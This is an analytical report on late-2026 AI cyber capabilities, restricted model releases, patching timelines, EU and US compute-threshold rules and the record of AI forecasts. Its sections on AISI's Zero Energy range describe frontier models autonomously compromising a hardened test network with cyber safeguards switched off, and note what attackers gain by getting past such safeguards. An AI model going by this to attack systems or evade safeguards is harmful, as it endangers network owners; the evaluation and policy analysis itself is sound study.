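These early networks were easy to attack because each model started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems.

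Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that it has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that NCSC reviewed the design. Both models solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

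The conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can nearly always beat Zero Energy as AISI set it up, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on other networks.

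The result is also the closest thing so far to a test of NCSC's 2025 forecast. Zero Energy doesn't settle whether the forecast was right if it referred only to attacks by real criminals or states on defended targets. If a laboratory demonstration counts, a fully automated attack on a hardened network had happened by the end of 2026. But NCSC had given this a 25% to 35% chance, so the outcome is weak evidence that the agency was miscalibrated.

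### How much time a restricted release buys

Restricting a model protects defenders only until attackers can get a comparable one elsewhere. One likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and users can easily bypass its safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The table adds these gaps to the date when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

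| Open-weight lag | Comparable open-weight model expected |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Early August 2026 |
| 6 months | Early October 2026 |
| 7 months | Early November 2026 |
| 10 months | Early February 2027 |

These dates hold only if open-weight developers match an unusually large jump as quickly as they matched ordinary progress. AISI cautioned that its figures could not be used to predict whether they will, so the wait could be longer.

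It could also be shorter, because a rival may release a comparable closed model first. Yaabot, a technology site, reports that Anthropic expected other laboratories to need six to 18 months. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within about a month. If Yaabot is right, Anthropic greatly overestimated how long its competitors would need, at least by this measure. However, a closed model is less useful to attackers than an open-weight one, because its developer can block requests and ban users.

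Defenders had to find the flaws, write patches and install them within this time. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), developers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Installing patches takes longer. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were already exploiting, and found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of them. About 8% were still unfixed after a year.

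Two weeks plus 55 days is 69 days, so a six- or seven-month lead is enough to fix half the affected systems if developers hear about the flaw early. For half to be safe by early November, developers had to know by the end of August. If the lead is only four months, they had to know by the end of May. The slowest organisations would not fix their systems in time in either case.

The number of flaws made this harder. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Even if all 75 patches came after 7 April, developers were patching fewer than 12 flaws a week. To patch the remaining 1,282 within six or seven months of the announcement, they would have needed to patch between 53 and 65 a week, about five times as many.

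Anthropic expected the pace to rise, because it usually gives developers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. But it said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Patching did speed up later, at least overall. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. These figures cover only the writing of patches, so they don't show how many organisations installed them in time to be protected.

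### Arguments over the restriction

The case for restricting Mythos Preview is that defenders could fix software flaws before attackers had a tool that made them easy to find. In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing a flaw in widely used software also protects organisations that never had access to the model, provided they install the update.

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In *Mythos or mirage*, an article from the security company Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) warned that enthusiasm for AI in this field usually comes before "a sobering reality check". UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that the model was about as good as its rivals on easier, isolated hacking tasks. Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's strongest claims, because it was keeping most of the flaws secret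 until developers had fixed them.

Much of this doubt has proved wrong. Security firms and Anthropic's staff examined 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 91% were real, although only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The isolated tasks did not show the model's main advantage, which was in long, multi-step attacks. AISI, which has no commercial interest in the model, found the same advantage in its tests.

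The critics have a better argument about harm. Martin noted in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in patches. By late November, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have prevented those attacks, though it may have prevented others that cannot be counted.

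Tech Jacks Solutions, which writes for corporate security staff, raised a separate complaint about unequal access. It told readers at mid-sized companies that they were "not in the room", though they would receive the resulting patches. Exclusion is still a disadvantage, because a company outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to check software it had written for itself, which no outside supplier will patch. NCSC had predicted such a divide in 2025, when it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027.

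Anthropic had a commercial interest too. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called the programme the company's "most concrete enterprise moat" and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can win customers by deciding who gets a scarce security tool, whether or not its reasons for the restriction are sound. The restriction was also imperfect. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a reported case of unauthorised access through an outside supplier within weeks of the announcement.

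OpenAI took a different approach in November, launching GPT-6.2 Astra with its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", and relying on safeguards to stop misuse. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the rating. This approach gives far more defenders access but depends on the safeguards working, and AISI's test with the safeguards off shows what an attacker could gain by getting past them.

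### Changes in official advice and planning

In April AISI advised getting the basics right, including regular security updates and strict control over who can use which systems. It expected more models like Mythos Preview but gave no date. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for a fundamental change. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, as quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

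NCSC's forecasts also moved earlier. In June it thought that by 2028 attackers would likely be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Five months later it was reporting AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses across several sectors. It is debatable whether these attacks were already "at scale", and if they were, the forecast of "by 2028" would still hold. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment.

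After the Zero Energy result, NCSC told all organisations to reassess their risk. Its advice, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, was to put fewer systems on the public internet and to install patches within hours. Many organisations patch far more slowly than that if they still take anything like the 55 days in Verizon's figures.

There is less evidence that banks and infrastructure operators have changed their plans than that officials want them to. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, has voiced similar concerns about AI. One bank in Anthropic's programme used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but that was not a change in how the bank plans for attacks. The clearest documented change is at software companies. Microsoft told customers to expect larger batches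 of patches for some time, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number.

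## How EU and US rules allow for the pace of AI progress

Software makers sped up their patching within months of Mythos Preview's announcement. Lawmakers rarely move that fast, so a law on AI has to work for models that nobody had built when it passed. The drafters of the main EU and US rules expected AI to change quickly, but they chose slow procedures for keeping up with it. The wording of these rules gives little support to Grey and Segerie's argument that regulators fail to plan for later models because they assume AI will advance gradually and predictably.

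### The EU's rules on uses of AI

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to how it was used. It would have banned a few practices, put strict duties on high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, and left most other AI alone. It included no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

The Commission expected AI to change. In its explanatory memorandum, it cited fast technological developments and said the definition of AI should be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The proposal also let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list. But the Commission judged a system's danger by its use. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous because of its abilities, which a list of uses doesn't cover well even with frequent updates.

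EU governments had started work on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. They agreed on a first version six days after its release, with most of the details still to be decided. The European Parliament proposed much fuller duties in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final ones that December, more than two and a half years after the law was first proposed.

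The Act still consists mostly of rules for specific uses, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts into four levels of risk. The Act's duties start in stages, and the EU changed some of the start dates in July 2026.

| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
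| High-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union delayed the high-risk duties because its institutions moved more slowly than lawmakers had expected, not because of a new view of AI progress. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late technical standards and the late creation of national bodies to apply the rules. Niestadt (2026) describes the same problems in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and according to the National Law Review it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun.

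The Commission wanted those duties to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. If the standards are late again, Parliament and the governments will face the same choice in 2027.

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month delay for high-risk uses. This growth matters less for the high-risk rules than it would for a rule about dangerous abilities, because an employer who ranks applicants with AI needs much the same records and human supervision however capable the model is. But more employers may be using AI this way by the time the duties begin.

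Only the new ban on sexual images responded to changes in the technology itself. The Digital Omnibus cites "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of tools that generate such images. The ban took effect almost two and a half years after the EU adopted the Act.

### The threshold for general-purpose models

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra legal duties apply. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a computer performs, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

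*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that this approach assumes the threshold "will remain a useful boundary as the field advances". This is a fair criticism of the number but not of the law, which requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art" (European Commission, *Article 51*). Possible reasons include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

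The underlying definition also depends on the state of the technology. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that qualified in 2024 might therefore fall short of the definition in 2027, even though its training computation would still exceed 10^25 floating-point operations.

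These provisions don't depend on a particular rate of progress, but they are slow to use. The Commission must first notice that a threshold needs changing and draft the change. Under Article 97, once the Commission adopts the new threshold, Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The threshold can take effect sooner if both say they won't object. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for computation at run time, reports that the threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

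Enforcement also came late. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Mythos Preview appeared between those dates. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

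### Why a fixed compute threshold ages

A fixed threshold for training computation becomes less useful over time for two reasons, which call for opposite corrections. Developers spend more on training each year, so more models exceed the threshold, including many that are no longer close to the best. Developers also find better methods, so a model can reach a given level of ability with less computation. Lawmakers should raise the threshold if the law is meant to cover the leading models, but lower it if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability.

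*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that once took C₀ operations takes, after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

| Years later | Computation needed, if it falls threefold a year | Computation needed, if it falls sixtyfold a year |
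|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The highest estimate may not hold for two years in a row. But even at the lowest, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations after two years using about a ninth of the computation. During a six-month objection period, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7. Lawmakers could not have solved this by writing an automatic yearly reduction into the Act, because the estimates are too far apart to determine its size.

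A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and this run-time computation does not count towards the training threshold. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses much more computation at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also finds that every existing compute threshold covers training and that none attaches duties to run-time computation.

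*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could break the whole approach. One reason it hasn't yet, according to the paper, is that many of the techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of computation. The paper suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of run-time computation. Regulators would then have to decide which models those are.

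### Forecasts and counts of models above the threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will cross these thresholds. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, with 40% going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. The table shows the medians of 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

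| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These totals are cumulative, so they overstate the number of models that a regulator has to deal with at once. The medians imply about 32 new models above the EU threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The figures also cover the whole world, including models that no one offers in Europe. But the forecast leaves out models that a company has substantially modified from someone else's, and that company may have duties of its own.

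Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell inside their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data that included those years, so later counts are a better test. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, up from 24 at the end of 2024. At that pace, the count would have reached about 42 by the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 45.

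But that list stops in mid-2025, so the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 can't be checked against a comparable public count. Indirect evidence fits the forecast reasonably well. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. One of the two growth estimates behind Kumar and Manning's forecast assumed 2.25-fold growth in the world's stock of AI computing power, with a rising share of it in use. However, sales figures don't show how developers divide that power among models, and the forecast depends heavily on that division.

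Even a good count of models above the threshold would be uncertain, because most developers no longer disclose how much computation they use. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred some of the others from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it lists another 22 models that might also be above the threshold. The true number in mid-2025 could therefore have been well over 50. The Commission will eventually have better figures, since developers must notify it within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

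Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 models would exceed the 10^26 threshold used in American rules by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was close, at 24, but the agreement adds little confidence because both forecasts use the same database.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would make a regulator's workload much easier to predict. But a model that is good at hacking does not become safer when someone trains one ten times as large, and this rule would stop covering new models of the smaller size just as they became cheap to build.

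### Developers' estimates under the Code of Practice

The EU has also asked developers to make forecasts themselves. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer must define risk tiers, similar to the capability thresholds in companies' own policies, and describe the safeguards each tier would need.

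The developer must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

This is a sensible way to handle an unknown rate of progress, because the companies have the best information about their next models and lawmakers don't have to guess the pace years ahead. The estimates could also be scored. If a developer gave a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and then reached it in three months, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, would have a good reason to doubt the developer's next estimate.

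The public may never see the results. Signatories send their safety frameworks to the AI Office but only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It isn't clear that any developer has published an estimate in the form the Code requires. Anthropic's 2023 forecast of when it would need stronger safeguards was similar, but it predates the Code.

Scoring forecasts also requires tier definitions to stay the same. A developer that changes a tier's definition, as Anthropic did for novel biological weapons, can avoid having its forecast scored as wrong, intentionally or not. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a new estimate under the old definition each time a developer redefines a tier.

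The Code asks signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. The Code partly allows for this with lighter tests between full evaluations. A developer can tie these tests to training and also to the amount of run-time computation, which the Act's threshold leaves out.

### American thresholds and deadlines

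The first American threshold was ten times as high as the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) notes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the order covered companies hosting very large computing clusters.

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The figure of 10^26 applied only until the secretary defined those conditions. This procedure was faster than the EU's because Congress did not have to approve changes.

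The order was also easier to abolish, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train, came out the following month. Epoch AI had calculated in an earlier report, *Tracking large-scale AI models*, that the best models would pass that level in 2024 if training computation kept growing fourfold a year, which was slightly too early. So the order ended before any publicly known model had crossed its threshold, although it had also required companies to report training that they were only planning.

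California used the same number in SB 53, a transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. Because one framework can cover all of a company's models, each additional model adds less work than it would under a rule that required a separate file for each one.

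SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The first recommendations are due within weeks, but they do not by themselves change the law. If the legislature passed an ordinary bill to adopt them in 2027, it would take effect in January 2028. By Kumar and Manning's medians, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have risen from 24 to 47 in the meantime, and the computation needed for a given ability would have fallen to a third or less.

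SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. As training becomes cheaper, a smaller company could build a model as dangerous as today's best and still avoid some of those duties. An annual review can catch this if the department looks at what small companies' models can do as well as how large the companies are.

The federal government's newest measures have deadlines a few months away. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside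 auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Four months from signing to standards is very quick compared with the AI Act, and only slightly longer than METR's latest doubling time. The tradeoff is that the commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment rather than a fine. The order of the dates is also awkward, because auditors are supposed to be in place a month before there are minimum standards for them to check.

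### Amodei's proposed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different way to allow for fast progress. Under his proposed law, a company that develops a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

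A fixed wait has an advantage over a fixed compute threshold because it slows development more as AI speeds up. Suppose a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, and does no useful work during the wait. A delay of 60 to 90 days would slow it by a quarter to a third. If AI shortened the cycle to two months, the same delay would slow it by 50% to 60%. However fast research became, the company could produce at most four to six such models a year. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

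Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on the test. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within 90 days but not 60. Active Site's trial of novices in a laboratory took almost eight months from its first session to publication. So the wait could give evaluators time to measure how much a model speeds up research, but not to repeat the best available study of biological risk.

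Someone would also have to define "much stronger". If the definition relied on benchmark scores, it would work less well as models approached the maximum scores. The definition could also encourage companies to release many small improvements, none of which would trigger a wait.

### Regulatory capture and the case for stable law

According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. The charge is plausible for assessments and embedded evaluators, which would take a much smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a new rival's. It is less clear for the waiting period, which would bind the leading company first and let others catch up while it lasted. But if each rival also had to wait when it reached the same level, the leader would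 keep its advantage.

Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all compete with Anthropic, yet they backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Some of the ideas also have a precedent that no AI company wrote. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of the September plan had already become law in Europe in August 2025, and that Amodei did not mention this.

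Another objection is that law should not follow technology so closely. Companies need to know their duties well before they apply, and auditors need rules that stay the same long enough to check compliance against them. Because of the Digital Omnibus, a company that sold AI for hiring could not be certain until a few days before the original deadline whether its duties would start in August 2026 or 16 months later. Companies that had prepared on time had spent the money earlier than necessary. Executive Order 14110 was easy to update but lasted only 15 months.

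Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion supports stable rules for how AI is used. If hospitals and employers take years to reorganise around AI, a law on how they use it can also take years without falling far behind. The argument does not extend to dangerous abilities such as Mythos Preview's hacking, which matter before AI is widely used.

Some critics of the EU want less regulation rather than delayed regulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because it moved the dates but left most of the requirements in place. In her view, better forecasts of AI progress would not have fixed the Act.

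Many experts think governments have fallen behind. The AI100 project, based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI every five years. Its third report appeared in November 2026, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) page describes the report's subject as a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". Expectations and governance can lag for separate reasons. Forecasters underestimated several AI abilities, but the EU postponed its high-risk duties because its standards and authorities weren't ready. An accurate forecast of AI progress would not have made them ready sooner.

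## Why the forecasts went wrong

Late standards explain Europe's delay, but not why so many forecasts were wrong. The forecasts erred in both directions, as the main cases show when grouped by what people were trying to predict.

| Target | Too slow | Close | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | MATH and MMLU for 2022; FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026 | RE-Bench and FrontierMath for 2025 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 for 2022; SWE-bench Verified for 2025 |
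| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest survey for 2025; superforecasters for 2026 | AI 2027 on OpenAI's revenue for 2025 | None so far |
| Use and usefulness | Share of work tasks done with AI, 2025 | Effects on GDP and jobs by 2026 | METR's trial of developers; Tesla's robotaxis; novices in a biology laboratory |
| Public reaction | None | None | Americans' concern about technology, 2025 |

Forecasts of revenue and of the share of work tasks done with AI don't fit a general pattern of underestimating what AI can do and overestimating how much people will use it. Todd reports that most forecasters expected the share of work tasks done with AI to be 4% at the end of 2025, but it was 5.7%.

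Forecasts of public reaction have the most one-sided record, though there are only a few of them. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error in AI 2027 was their forecast of public attention to AI. They wonder whether they chose the wrong measure, since their chosen survey shows no change even though AI seems much more prominent than a year ago.

How far ahead people forecast made less difference than one might expect. In Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy (2023), the Metaculus crowd did about as well on questions that resolved after two years as on those that resolved within one. It isn't fair to compare these with forecasts over decades, such as the AI researchers' date of 2054 for solving a famous mathematics problem. The longer forecasts look much worse, but until their dates arrive, they can only be proved wrong by progress that is faster than predicted.

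No group of forecasters always erred in the same direction. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than other groups did in 2022, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Company leaders usually overestimated AI progress, at least in their most prominent predictions. The AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AI advanced faster than it actually did, then built a model that greatly underestimated progress. Any explanation that implies a forecaster will always underestimate progress is therefore incomplete.

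### Stale starting figures

Some forecasters projected the trend correctly but started from an inaccurate baseline. On Cybench, about half the forecast error came from the outdated score that AI Digest gave its respondents.

The SWE-bench Verified forecasts are evidence against this explanation. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports Epoch AI's finding that some of the slower forecasts started from 55%, the figure in the original survey, although the best score had reached 62% by the end of December. An outdated figure should have made the forecasts too low, but the median forecast was 7 points too high.

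For revenue, the stale starting figure explains only about 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth. A stale figure accounts for a smaller share of the error in longer-range forecasts, because errors in the growth rate build up every year.

### Steady progress on a curved scale

Todd blames some of his own errors on misjudging what steady progress looks like in percentages. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark has doubled its score, though it seems to have gained almost nothing. An equal improvement starting from 10% would take it to about 20%, not 12%.

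Doubling can't continue for long on a test with a maximum of 100%, so forecasters often use log-odds instead. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. A common statistical model of test results, which Epoch AI uses to combine mathematics benchmarks, shows why this scale makes sense. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as:

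p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Rearranging the formula gives a(θ − b) as the log-odds of a correct answer, so if ability rises by a constant amount each month, the log-odds do too.

Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04. The same factor takes 10% to 18.5%, which is close to Todd's 20%. The table repeats the step from 2% to 4% under three assumptions about what stays constant.

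| Equal steps of progress | Same number of points | Same percentage growth | Same rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | Impossible | 60% |
| 7 | 16% | Impossible | 75% |

The three forecasts are almost the same after two steps, but after six, one is at 14% and another at 60%. Scores on a real benchmark usually climb more gradually than those in the last column, because the questions vary in difficulty and models learn to answer the easier ones first.

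FrontierMath scores support Todd's explanation, but they also show that extrapolating in log-odds is very sensitive to the starting score. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. The same rise in log-odds over the next year would take it to 96%, and it reached 94% by September. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24%, announced only weeks after the 2% figure, would have projected 60%. Epoch AI measured o3 at closer to 19% in its own tests, and starting from that score would give 67%.

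Curved scales can also lead forecasters to predict progress that is too fast. The respondents who expected a rapid climb on SWE-bench Verified reasoned just as the log-odds model implies, and their forecasts were too high. On RE-Bench, a few forecasts exceeded the highest score the test's designers thought possible, about 1.8.

### Averaging an old trend with a new one

In early 2025 forecasters had two trends to choose from. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. One forecaster, Todd, didn't know whether the faster pace would last, and often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends.

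Averaging the two trends gives 11.5 points a year. Between March 2025, when Todd published his first figures, and the end of 2026, that forecast would fall about 6 points behind the faster trend, or five months of progress. Todd's FrontierMath forecast from August 2025 was more than three years too slow, so averaging can explain only a small part of that error.

Epoch AI later tested which kind of curve would have predicted new results best. For three of four measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for older models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep, so a single line through all the data would have been too flat.

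The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for such conditions. A forecaster who had switched to the faster trend for WeirdML would have been wrong, though Epoch AI had only a year of data from before reasoning models and might have missed a change. Averaging doesn't explain the biggest early miss, since Minerva's MATH score came almost two years before the acceleration.

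I would be too harsh to call every average a mistake.

A forecaster who thinks the two trends are equally likely can reasonably put the median between them, but the range should include both. In Todd's two clear misses, the outcomes fell outside his stated ranges, so those ranges were too narrow as well as too low.

Forecasters also wrongly expected progress to slow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how its author expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but reversed this view after seeing how much models could do on very large programming tasks with better supporting software.

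### Hard, therefore distant

Many forecasters reason that if a task is very difficult for people, AI won't manage it for a long time. The low forecasts for unsolved mathematics rested largely on this argument. So did some of the low forecasts for OSWorld, where cautious respondents thought using a computer required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of the benchmark without looking at the screen.

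In another example, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after AI began solving open mathematics problems. By then AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

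But difficulty still matters. Cotra gave AI only a 20% chance of being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests by the end of 2026, and as of August it was nowhere near doing so. The forecasters who expected novices with AI to succeed in a biology laboratory would have been more accurate if they had given more weight to the difficulty of the work.

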